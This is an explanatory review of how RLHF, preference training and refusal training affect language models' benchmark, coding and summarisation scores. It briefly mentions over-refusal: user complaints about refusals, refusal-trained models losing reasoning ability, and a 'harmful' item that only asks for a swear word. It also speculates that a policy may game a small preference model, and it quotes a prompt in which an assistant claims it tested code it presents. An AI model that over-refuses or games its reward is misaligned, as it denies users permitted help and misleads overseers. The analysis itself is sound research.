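TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Context distillation slightly improved the largest models' scores on it. When Askell and colleagues used examples from TruthfulQA as the prompt, scores rose much more. Evidently the models could already produce many of the right answers, but the prompt had to show more clearly what kind of answer to give. Askell and colleagues took this as a sign that TruthfulQA does not pose a hard alignment problem. They also warned that heavier training might lower performance more than a prompt does.

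### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, along with three further trained versions of each size. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, the second had reinforcement learning, and the third had reinforcement learning with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. InstructGPT normally refers to the third version.

The team highlights losses on four tests:

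- SQuAD 2.0 has 11,873 questions about short background passages. The model must answer from the passage, or reply "Not in background" if the answer isn't there.
- DROP has 9,536 questions that require a little reasoning about a passage. One passage gives a city's population by age, and the question is which age group had the second most people (25 to 44, with 15.3%).
- HellaSwag has 10,042 descriptions of everyday scenes, each with several possible continuations. One scene shows people water-skiing, and in one of the wrong-looking endings they fall on a rock surface.
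- The translation test has 1,500 French sentences to put into English, including one about earning a decent but not extravagant wage.

HellaSwag scores are percentages of correct choices. For SQuAD and DROP, the F1 score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the expected answer. For translation, the BLEU score measures overlap with a reference translation. The table gives the results for the largest models.

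| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning plus original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | None | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | A few | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | None | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | A few | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | None | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | A few | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
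| HellaSwag | None | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | A few | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Reinforcement learning without pretraining text left the model below GPT-3 on all four tests, whether or not the prompt contained examples. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the loss. With examples in the prompt, the resulting model, InstructGPT, matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and beat it on HellaSwag, but remained a few points behind on DROP and translation.

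The largest model lost the most points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if large networks have more room for new skills, as Anthropic's researchers argued. This table shows how many points GPT-3's scores fell after reinforcement learning without the original training text, when the prompt contained no examples.

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 20.6 |
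| DROP | 3.0 | 7.6 | 14.5 |
| French to English | 10.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 |
| HellaSwag | 4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

With examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter model's score fell the most on all four benchmarks. On SQuAD without examples, it scored 43.7, below the 45.4 of the 1.3-billion-parameter model given the same training.

Some of this loss may come from the scoring. Suppose the expected answer to the DROP question is "25 to 44" and a model writes "It was people aged 25 to 44". All three expected words are present, so recall is 1, but only three of the seven words in the answer match, so precision is 3/7. F1 combines the two:

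F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.6.

The model has read the passage correctly but loses 40% of the marks for answering in a sentence, as people usually prefer an assistant to do. The supervised model's DROP scores fit this explanation. It trailed GPT-3 by 12 points without examples but matched it when given a few examples of how to answer.

Wordiness is a weaker explanation for the effects of reinforcement learning. The few-shot prompts included examples of short answers, but the reinforcement-learning model still scored 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD. It also scored 13 points lower on translation, where a natural answer is about as long as the expected one. Either the model followed the examples badly or it had become worse at the tasks, and both would be losses for someone who wanted to use it with few-shot prompts.

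Subtracting one column of the table from the next does not reliably isolate the effect of a single training stage, because reinforcement learning did not start from the supervised model shown. That model had made 16 passes over the labelers' demonstrations, while reinforcement learning started from a version trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. A longer run with a 1.3-billion-parameter model gives better evidence about the stages. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for twice the usual number of episodes, with pretraining text mixed in throughout. Its scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and drifted slightly below them during reinforcement learning.

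Training raised some scores. On TruthfulQA, an automatic marker rated 25% of answers from the largest GPT-3 both true and informative. That share was 27% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 75% after reinforcement learning. Human raters found a smaller improvement. The gain also depended on the prompt. When the model was told to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, 88% of its answers were true but only 38% were both true and informative.

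The benchmark losses had little effect on labelers' preferences. They liked the InstructGPT versions trained with and without pretraining text mixed in about equally, although the two differ by 16 points or more on SQuAD. One reason is that OpenAI's customers rarely asked for reading comprehension. Questions about a supplied text made up 2.6% of the sampled requests and extracting information another 1.9%, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The team also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and T0, two public collections of benchmark tasks with written instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models in 78% and 79% of comparisons, respectively.

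### What Anthropic's larger models gained

Bai and colleagues compared plain language models with RLHF models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, at sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used seven tests, counting ARC's easy and challenge sets separately.

| Test | What it asks | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions from many academic subjects, with four options | How many elements are in the subgroup of Z₂₄ generated by 18? (4) |
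| ARC, easy and challenge sets | School science, with options | Why is photosynthesis the foundation of most food webs? |
| OpenBookQA | Basic science, with four options | What are frilled sharks and angler fish, which live far below the surface? (Deep sea animals) |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of a scene | Does a man sitting on a roof start pulling up roofing, or wrap a pair of skis? |
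| Lambada | The last word of a passage | "I don't care about…" (signs) |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge, without options | Which musical featured the song "The Street Where You Live"? (*My Fair Lady*) |

The MMLU question is easier than it looks. Repeatedly adding 18, and subtracting 24 whenever the total reaches 24 or more, produces only four numbers: 18, 12, 6 and 0.

In the zero-shot tests, RLHF improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on everything except TriviaQA. In the few-shot tests, they did about as well on average as the same models without RLHF. Bai and colleagues call the smaller models' losses severe and the larger models' gains modest. They put the dividing line between losses and gains at about 10 billion parameters, but they had no model between 2.7 and 13 billion, so it could be anywhere in that range. It would probably move with different data or a different training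 recipe.

They conclude from this that anyone who studied only small models and extrapolated would be wrong about large ones. However, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model is far above the supposed dividing line and its benchmark scores still fell a great deal, so large size does not prevent such losses under every version of RLHF.

TriviaQA, the exception, depends most directly on remembering facts. A model taking MMLU can recognise the right answer among four, and a Lambada passage contains clues to the missing word, but TriviaQA questions come without answer options or such clues. RLHF may therefore have made the large models somewhat worse at recalling facts in a way the other tests don't detect.

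Another possible reason is that the RLHF models had learned the answers but phrased them in ways the test didn't accept. Bai and colleagues point out that RLHF narrows the range of answers a model is likely to give, and that in a rigidly formatted test all the acceptable answers may fall outside that range. TriviaQA accepts several answers to each question. For the song, they include "My Fair Lady (2010 film)" and "Enry Iggins", but the list can't cover every way an assistant might phrase a reply.

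The models also lost some of their original skill at predicting text. Bai and colleagues took models already trained further on Python code and measured how well they predicted answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. RLHF made the predictions worse, probably because it trained the models for a different objective, but the RLHF models better distinguished popular answers from unpopular ones. That trade-off may be good for a chatbot, but a claim of "no tax" can apply only to the particular tests used.

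### Why the two companies got different results

HellaSwag is the only test of general ability that both Anthropic and OpenAI used, so it is the best check on whether their results really conflict. Anthropic's large models improved on it after RLHF, while OpenAI's largest model fell by about four points without examples in the prompt and about three with them. Wordy answers can't explain the difference, because both teams had their models choose between complete endings.

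Supervised fine-tuning could account for this. OpenAI's largest supervised model, which had no reinforcement learning, had already lost three points on HellaSwag without examples and five with them. Anthropic skipped supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's 16 passes over the training data may have been unusually damaging, since the supervised models began to overfit after the first. Ouyang and colleagues continued because further passes improved human ratings. But reinforcement learning started from a version trained for only two passes, so the table can't show how much of the final models' loss came from supervised fine-tuning.

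The other tests differ in ways that favour Anthropic's models. In four of Anthropic's six benchmarks, the model picks from a list of options or endings. OpenAI's largest losses all came from tests in which the model writes its answer, and the evaluation cut that answer off at the first line break. If a model opened with a polite introductory line, the evaluation would have discarded the rest of its answer. Nobody has reported how Anthropic's 2022 models score on SQuAD or the translation test, so the apparent disagreement may partly reflect what each team chose to measure.

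The size of the preference models may also have mattered. OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models for policies of every size because it found that training reward models at 175 billion could be unstable. Its largest policy was about 29 times the size of its reward model. Anthropic trained preference models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were better at telling good policies from less good ones. Training may give a large policy more ways to get high scores from a small preference model without doing better work, which would explain why GPT-3's losses grew with size. This is a guess, which could be tested by training the same policy with preference models of several sizes.

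Bai and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch with data from 52-billion-parameter models is a simpler possible cause of the lower scores in Anthropic's small models. This weakens the claim that preference training must lower small models' scores, but does not affect the large models' gains.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model does not explain why Anthropic's models lost less on benchmarks than OpenAI's. OpenAI usually set this penalty at 0.02, 20 times Anthropic's value.

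### The argument for a negative alignment tax

The forum post *The case for a negative alignment tax* draws a general lesson from these gains, arguing that alignment can make a system more capable, so that the tax falls below zero. It presents this as better than a tax of exactly zero because companies have enormous financial reasons to build more capable AI and would need no persuasion to adopt a safety technique that also improved performance.

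RLHF is their main example. They cite the Anthropic results and point out that all the leading companies use RLHF, probably more to compete than out of concern about catastrophic risk. They say that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is far more useful than its base version, but they give no scores for either.

Wide adoption shows that RLHF makes a product people want, but it is much weaker evidence that RLHF adds ability. A base model that responds to a request for a story with three more writing assignments is a poor product, however much it knows. If RLHF adds ability, the trained model should still outperform the base model in few-shot tests, where both see worked examples.

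Ouyang and colleagues' scores allow a comparison of InstructGPT before and after preference training. In SST, one of their other tests, the model judges whether a snippet from a film review is positive or negative. In RTE, it judges whether a conclusion follows from a short passage, for instance whether a passage saying that maglev technology is "technically ready" for commercial use implies that maglev trains are in commercial use. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

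| Test and model size | GPT-3, no examples | InstructGPT, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | InstructGPT, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1.3 billion | 59.2 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| SST, 6 billion | 61.6 | 90.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 |
| RTE, 6 billion | 61.7 | 65.7 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| RTE, 175 billion | 56.3 | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| HellaSwag, 175 billion | 78.1 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 82.0 |

The SST results are a fairly clear example of training bringing out an ability the model already had. At 6 billion parameters, training raised the score by more than 28 points when the prompt contained no examples. Putting fifteen examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by even more, and the trained model had no advantage when both were given them. The zero-shot scores alone would therefore give the false impression that training had taught GPT-3 to recognise a bad review.

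The best evidence of new ability is the RTE result at 175 billion parameters, where InstructGPT stayed 15 points ahead even with examples in the prompt. A gap this large is unlikely to be luck, even though the test has only 277 questions. However, with the same number of examples, the largest GPT-3 did worse than the 6-billion-parameter version, which suggests that the prompt was a poor way to elicit the larger model's ability. At 6 billion parameters, InstructGPT's lead was 1.5 points.

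The HellaSwag gain is small but reliable, given more than 10,000 questions. It more likely came from the extra exposure to ordinary text than from human feedback, because reinforcement learning without the original text lowered the score.

Anthropic's results suggest the same. Its large models improved only on zero-shot tests. On TruthfulQA, RLHF closed a bit less than half of the gap between the plain model's zero-shot score and its score with worked examples. The 2022 evidence therefore suggests that preference training improves a model's usable ability, but gives little reason to believe that it adds knowledge or reasoning skill. This distinction matters when estimating what a base model could do if misused.

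It is also unclear which part of the training is responsible for the effects. One reader replied to the forum post that RLHF rewards answers both for being helpful and for being harmless. He expected that if raters were told to ignore harmlessness, the resulting model would be at least as capable, and he noted that users already complain about refusals. The post's writers answered that refusals are a small part of the difference between a base model and a finished assistant. That is probably right, but it doesn't answer the objection, since most of that difference could come from the helpfulness training. The benchmark comparisons described here can't settle the question, because InstructGPT had little training in refusal and Anthropic's tested models had both kinds of training at once. A better test would compare a helpful-only model and a mixed one on the same benchmarks.

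Another reader pointed out that even a real gain in capability would not necessarily make a safe system easier to build than a dangerous one, because a developer can use the same reinforcement learning with a different reward. The writers agreed and said their hopes depend on finding techniques that cannot improve performance without also improving safety.

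## Experiments with coding and summarisation

Developers often want a model to have a particular skill, such as programming, and also to behave as an assistant. Bai and colleagues studied two such skills. For coding, they applied their usual preference training to models already specialised in Python, then tested the programs those models wrote. For summarisation, they trained only preference models, which score summaries but don't write them. They concluded that RLHF is "fully compatible with training for specialized skills", a claim that the coding experiment supports better than the summarisation one does.

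### Assistant training without code

The coding models were language models trained further on Python code from GitHub. Bai and colleagues then ran ordinary RLHF on them with the static HH data. Nobody had told the crowdworkers to ask for code, and the researchers thought most of them probably knew little about programming. The comparisons and prompts therefore contained hardly any code, although the preference models' earlier training on public data may have included a little.

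This makes the experiment a good test of forgetting, since nothing in the reward protected the skill.

The researchers tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. Each problem gives the opening of a function and a short description of what it should do. A problem might ask for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The model writes the rest of the function, and the evaluators run the result against several tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage.

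RLHF lowered the coding scores of the smaller models and raised those of the larger ones, as it had on general benchmarks. The team left out the model with about 3 billion parameters because they had difficulty training it stably. That size is just below the point where losses turned into gains on the general benchmarks, so the coding results do little to locate that point.

### Counting correct programs

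The simplest HumanEval score is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests. More generally, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. A high pass@k is useful to someone who can generate many programs, test them all and keep one that works.

To estimate it, evaluators have the model write n programs for a problem, count the number c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

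C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random group of k contains only failures. Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 3 of them pass. For k = 1 the fraction is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible groups, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. Treating 0.3 as the true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 0.83, but this simpler method underestimates pass@5 on average. The benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all the problems.

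Two models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly at larger k. If one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves one and never the other, both have a pass@1 of 0.5. With five attempts per problem, the first model reaches 0.97 and the second stays at 0.5.

RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, so Bai and colleagues were concerned that their results would depend heavily on how they sampled the programs. They tested the 52-billion-parameter model with and without RLHF at five temperatures and two top-p values. Temperature determines how often the model picks less probable words, and top-p excludes the least probable ones altogether. The RLHF version's best result was higher at every k they tested from 1 to 100. Both versions' scores are slightly too high because the researchers chose the settings on the test problems themselves, but they did so in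 the same way for both.

### Why the coding gain was probably not new skill

Bai and colleagues emphasise that the gains were modest, and slightly smaller than those from prompting the Python model with coding examples. That prompt also described a helpful and honest assistant, who stated before the function's code began that it had tested the function and knew it was correct.

A prompt of a few paragraphs raised scores more than RLHF did, which suggests that the model could already write many of these programs. Bai and colleagues presume that RLHF helped by improving general instruction-following. Their comparison doesn't include the RLHF model with the same prompt, so it is unclear whether the gains from prompting and RLHF would add up.

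The RLHF models were also tested on prompts containing buggy code. Such prompts usually make a language model write worse programs, because it continues in the style of the prompt. Despite being trained to be helpful, the RLHF models did no better than their starting models on these prompts, even after another search over sampling settings.

The team measured how well these models programmed, but not how helpful or harmless crowdworkers found them. The experiment therefore tests whether RLHF damages coding ability, but doesn't test whether Python training makes RLHF less effective.

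### Judging summaries

The summarisation experiment reused data from an earlier OpenAI project. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues had people compare pairs of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and trained a model to write the kind people preferred. Their method was a forerunner of the RLHF that developers now use for assistants.

Bai and colleagues rewrote each comparison of summaries as a conversation in which a user asks for a summary of an article and the assistant supplies one. They trained preference models on the helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) comparisons, on the summary comparisons, or on both. The large models trained on both did as well on each kind of comparison as the models trained on that kind alone.

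Summarisation data mix much more easily with helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) data than those two mix with each other, and Bai and colleagues regard the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as relatively unique. The HH data do not teach a preference model to mark down good summaries. The summary requests also all begin with the same sentence, which should make it easy for a preference model to recognise them and apply a separate standard.

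No model wrote a summary in this experiment, and a preference model that ranks answers well can still produce a bad policy. To find out whether assistant training harms summarisation, researchers would need to compare the accuracy and length of summaries of the same articles by policies with and without that training. Bai and colleagues limit their claim to preference modelling in the body of their paper, but not in the abstract, where the phrase "fully compatible" appears.

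### Coding scores after each stage of training

More recent developers publish coding scores for each stage of training, so readers can see the effect of preference training alone. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) do this in *Apertus 1.5* for two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, built mainly by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. After supervised fine-tuning, the models went through reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) on comparisons between answers. The smaller model also had a short final stage that trained it to follow the project's published charter of principles.

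The table gives the percentage of problems solved after each stage. MBPP is another set of short Python tasks.

| Model and test | Supervised fine-tuning | Plus checkable tasks | Plus preferences | Plus charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, HumanEval | 85.3 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| 8 billion, MBPP | 48.6 | 51.6 | 51.2 | 52.6 |
| 70 billion, HumanEval | 89.6 | 91.8 | 88.6 | not used |
| 70 billion, MBPP | 54.2 | 56.4 | 62.2 | not used |

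Preference training lowered HumanEval scores by about three points at both model sizes, or around five of the 164 problems. It raised the larger model's MBPP score by almost six points and barely changed the smaller model's. These results show no sign of a general loss of coding ability.

These scores are comparable only with each other. The released 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.5 on HumanEval in this series and 68.8 in a separate set of runs for the release, a gap several times larger than any effect in the table.

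The HumanEval results look much worse in the models' optional mode, in which they write out their reasoning first. The smaller model's score fell at every stage, from 51.4 after supervised fine-tuning to 26.2 at the end. The larger model's score dropped from 65.0 to 37.5 after training on checkable tasks, then recovered to 59.7 after preference training. But MBPP scores in the same mode rose at every stage. If the models had become worse at programming, both scores should have fallen, so a problem with the format of the HumanEval answers is more likely. Xu and colleagues warn that evaluations can cut off a reasoning model's answer or fail to find it.

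The preference stage differed from Anthropic's experiment in that about a sixth of its prompts concerned code and another language model supplied the preferences. The charter stage is closer to the 2022 design, since it used about 8,000 safety prompts that raise questions of values. Both coding scores rose by between 1 and 2.5 points. After the release, the team tried the same stage on the larger model, having fixed a technical mismatch that had spoiled an earlier attempt, and coding improved by 1.1%. The training was very light, though, with 117 updates and a low learning rate for the smaller model, so it is weak evidence about the effects of heavier training.

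### How strongly to train

While searching for good settings, the Apertus team saw preference training with online DPO seriously damage coding. In online DPO, the model being trained writes several new answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the best and worst become the training pair. The team applied settings that had worked for the 8-billion-parameter model to an earlier 70-billion-parameter one, whose average coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3 and mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7.

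Other scores went up, with instruction-following gaining 11 points and safety 12. The average over all benchmarks also rose, from 46.3 to 47.6, so anyone who checked only the average would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers then cut the learning rate by more than half and strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With these settings, coding scored 60.0 or 61.0, practically the same as before training, and the overall average was higher too. The starting model and the kind of training were the same, so the earlier coding loss came from the more aggressive settings and was avoidable.

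The harsh settings did not always cause a loss. When the team used them on the newer 70-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on checkable tasks, its coding score stayed at about 74. A developer therefore can't assume that settings safe for one model will be safe for another.

A search on an earlier 8-billion-parameter model shows that chat quality and coding ability don't always improve together. The runs used offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons. The researchers measured chat quality with AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's replies with another model's.

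| | AlpacaEval | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.1 | 65.0 | 36.0 |
| Settings with the best overall average | 30.2 | 70.2 | 40.2 |
| Settings with the best AlpacaEval score | 44.1 | 59.6 | 29.8 |

With the first group of settings, chat and coding improved together. The second group, which penalised moving away from the starting model one-fifth as strongly, improved chat further but left the model worse at coding than before. A developer who chose settings by chat score alone would have picked the second group.

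Preference training can also improve a reasoning model's coding. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applied RLHF to an 8-billion-parameter model straight after supervised fine-tuning. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, the model's accuracy rose significantly at every level of difficulty, even though its reasoning became much shorter. Its reasoning had been long-winded after supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF may have helped by getting it to the answer sooner. Later instruction-following training shortened its reasoning by another 20% and lowered accuracy by only 0.5%.

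### Comparisons about code itself

If general preferences have mixed effects on coding, one alternative is to collect preferences about programs. *Focused-DPO* (2025) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter coding model trained by DPO on about 93,000 such examples. The model solved 73% of HumanEval problems after supervised fine-tuning and 84% after DPO, an increase of 17 problems. On a stricter version of the tests, its score rose from 68% to 76%.

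However, relevant comparisons do not guarantee a gain. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that fill gaps in existing code. The training data included wrong completions that stronger models had generated. On one group of tests, DPO scored 7 to 49 percentage points lower than supervised fine-tuning. ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty for the wrong answer, usually scored within two points of supervised fine-tuning alone.

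This difference may come from what each method optimises. DPO raises the probability of the right completion relative to the wrong one, so it can make the right one less probable as long as the wrong one falls faster. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both directly raise the probability of the right completion. Some of the loss could also be a matter of style, because the tests required an exact match with the original code and would have failed a correct completion that used a different variable name.

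### Tests in place of raters

Developers can evaluate code for many tasks by running it, without asking for anyone's opinion. During the stage with checkable tasks, Xu and colleagues used tests instead of a preference model, giving a program a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

In that stage, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and the training algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven. Suppose three of the eight programs pass. Each passing program gets a reward of 1 and the other seven average 2/7, so training raises its probability in proportion to the difference, 0.71. Each failing program gets 0 against an average of 3/7, so training lowers its probability in proportion to 0.43. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the differences are all zero, so the algorithm discards the group.

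Test results have clear advantages over the crowdworker preferences Anthropic had in 2022. Crowdworkers with little knowledge of programming can't reliably spot a bug, and a confident explanation may sway them. Running the code takes no expertise or patience, and the wording of the answer doesn't affect whether the program passes. But tests only cover the cases their writers thought to include, and they don't measure whether the code is readable or whether the user asked for the right thing.

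About 37,000 of the 349,000 tasks in this stage for the Apertus models were code, and most of the rest were mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following. Training on the whole mixture raised the coding scores by 0.7 to 3 points. On MBPP, the larger model gained more from the preference stage that followed. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, by contrast, a final stage of reinforcement learning on code gave the largest boost to programming accuracy, mostly on medium and hard problems, and the model's reasoning became much longer again.

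These stages make it harder to tell whether general preference training harms coding. When training on code comes last, as in *Nemotron-Cascade*, it can repair earlier harm, so the finished model's score won't show the damage. The Apertus models had their preference training after training on code, so their scores are a better guide to the effect of preference training.

### Length and accuracy in summaries

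Recent evidence on summarisation is scarcer. The studies mostly train models on preferences about summaries or similar documents, rather than testing how general assistant training affects summarisation.

According to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), human raters disproportionately favour longer answers, preference models learn this bias, and policies trained on their scores become too wordy. This is a particular problem for summaries, which should be short. A simple remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every extra word. However, the paper finds that the bias does not grow linearly with length, so a fixed amount will be too much for some answers and too little for others.

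Preference training doesn't always lengthen answers. When the Apertus researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter model with each method, offline DPO raised the average reply length from 253 tokens to 501, while online DPO reduced it to 231. The offline comparisons used answers from 24 different models, and the better answers may have been much longer than the worse ones. Online DPO compares the policy's own attempts with each other, and the judge is instructed to value concise answers. These were chat replies, but the choice of method could plausibly affect summaries too.

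In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a related task, in which a model writes a short report on a chest X-ray. Asking radiologists to compare thousands of reports would be too expensive, so they had the model write four reports for each case and automatically scored each against one a radiologist had already written. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring reports became a training pair.

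After training, higher scores on GREEN, which uses a language model to look for clinical errors, tended to go with longer reports. BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity, showed no such trend. Hein and colleagues responded with a version of GREEN that, when a report is longer than the radiologist's, divides its score by the ratio of the two lengths. A 60-word report with a score of 0.36 would drop to 0.24 if the radiologist had used 40 words. Their best model wrote better reports without losing average performance on six other X-ray tasks, such as identifying diseases and answering questions about an image.

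A summary also has to be faithful to its source. *TrueBrief* (2026) describes using DPO to make small language models summarise more faithfully, with rejected summaries created by inserting false statements into good ones. The models were most faithful when the training data included both statements that contradict the source and statements the source doesn't support. Inserting far more falsehoods made the results worse, possibly because a summary full of errors is easy to reject and teaches a model little about catching a single wrong date.

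Some work described as RLHF uses no human comparisons. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a Norwegian model to summarise news with a reward for similarity to an existing summary. Another language model turns each summary into a vector, or list of numbers, and the reward is higher the closer the two vectors are in direction. This method is inexpensive and needs no raters. But a summary that differs from the existing one only in wrongly saying that a minister resigned could still earn a high reward.

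## Adding safety to a skilled model, and a skill to a safe model

Developers can train a model for safety and for a skill in either order, and the later training can damage what the earlier training achieved. In 2022, Bai and colleagues gave assistant training to models that already specialised in Python, and the large ones programmed slightly better afterwards. Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and many of the losses in skill have been large. Others start with a model that refuses harmful requests, train it in mathematics or reasoning, and check whether it still refuses.

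### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. The main one was s1.1-32B, which its makers built by fine-tuning Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, on about 1,000 questions with worked reasoning.

Huang and colleagues then trained s1.1-32B to refuse, using supervised fine-tuning on two datasets separately, with five passes over 1,000 examples each time. DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, pairs every harmful question with the same short reasoning and a flat refusal. The examples in SafeChain contain long reasoning that another model wrote.

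To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection and had a classifier judge the answers. They measured reasoning with 30 problems from the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition), 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
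|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |

Ten minutes of DirectRefusal training on eight processors almost eliminated harmful answers, but left the model worse on all three reasoning tests than the ordinary assistant it was built from. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average reasoning score by seven points. Some of this smaller loss could be due to chance, since the model solved three fewer AIME problems and answered 14 fewer GPQA questions correctly.

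The researchers measured reasoning on the other two models with GPQA alone. DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points. With SafeChain, one of the models, which DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained on its own R1 model's reasoning, lost only one point, but it still gave harmful answers 42% of the time, down from 51%. The third model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points with SafeChain, while its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's reasoning accuracy without making it safer.

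The harmful questions also vary widely in seriousness. One example asks for a Spanish swear word, and supplying one counts as a harmful answer by this measure.

### Rewriting the examples in the model's own style

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from training a model on text unlike its own. They therefore have the model rewrite the reasoning and the answer of each safety example separately, in its own words, before it trains on them. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, a filter replaces it with the original text. Supervised fine-tuning then proceeds as usual.

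They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model, using DirectRefusal and two other sets of about 1,000 examples, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The reasoning in STAR-1 checks each request against written safety policies. The reasoning in R1-ACT follows a fixed pattern of understanding the request, judging whether it is harmful, and deciding how to respond.

The reasoning average in the table covers GPQA, MATH500, MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects) and a set of school arithmetic problems. The safe-response column averages results on three collections of harmful requests, some of which try to trick the model.

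| Safety examples | GPQA | MATH500 | Reasoning average | Safe responses | Harmful answers, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 81.4 | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 25.8 | 10.2 | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 31.3 | 54.3 | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
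| R1-ACT, original | 24.7 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

GPQA questions have four options, so the models trained on the original DirectRefusal and R1-ACT examples did no better than guessing. Rewriting the examples recovered most of the lost accuracy in both cases. It helped much less with STAR-1, which had lowered accuracy the least. Even with the best rewritten set, the MATH500 score remained about 16 points below its starting level.

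The two safety columns show very different results for R1-ACT. Models trained on it responded safely to 98% of the requests in three collections but gave harmful answers to 40% of those in a fourth. The questions and the judging models both differ, so researchers who claim that training has "restored" safety need to name the test.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from missing or unreadable answers rather than weaker reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the model trained on the original R1-ACT examples scored 4.3%. This is worse than guessing, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the evaluation could parse. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together, a limit that could have cut off some responses. They also found that the trained models relied on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". They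 cite this to explain why the models' answers to mathematics problems shared so few words with the original model's, so the refusal training apparently affected those answers too.

### How much safety training a model needs

Xie and colleagues also increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, and the model's reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second series, they kept the total at 600 and increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both series appear to include the same setting, 600 original examples, but its accuracy was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. Individual figures in this study may therefore be off by ten points or more, though the trends are much larger.

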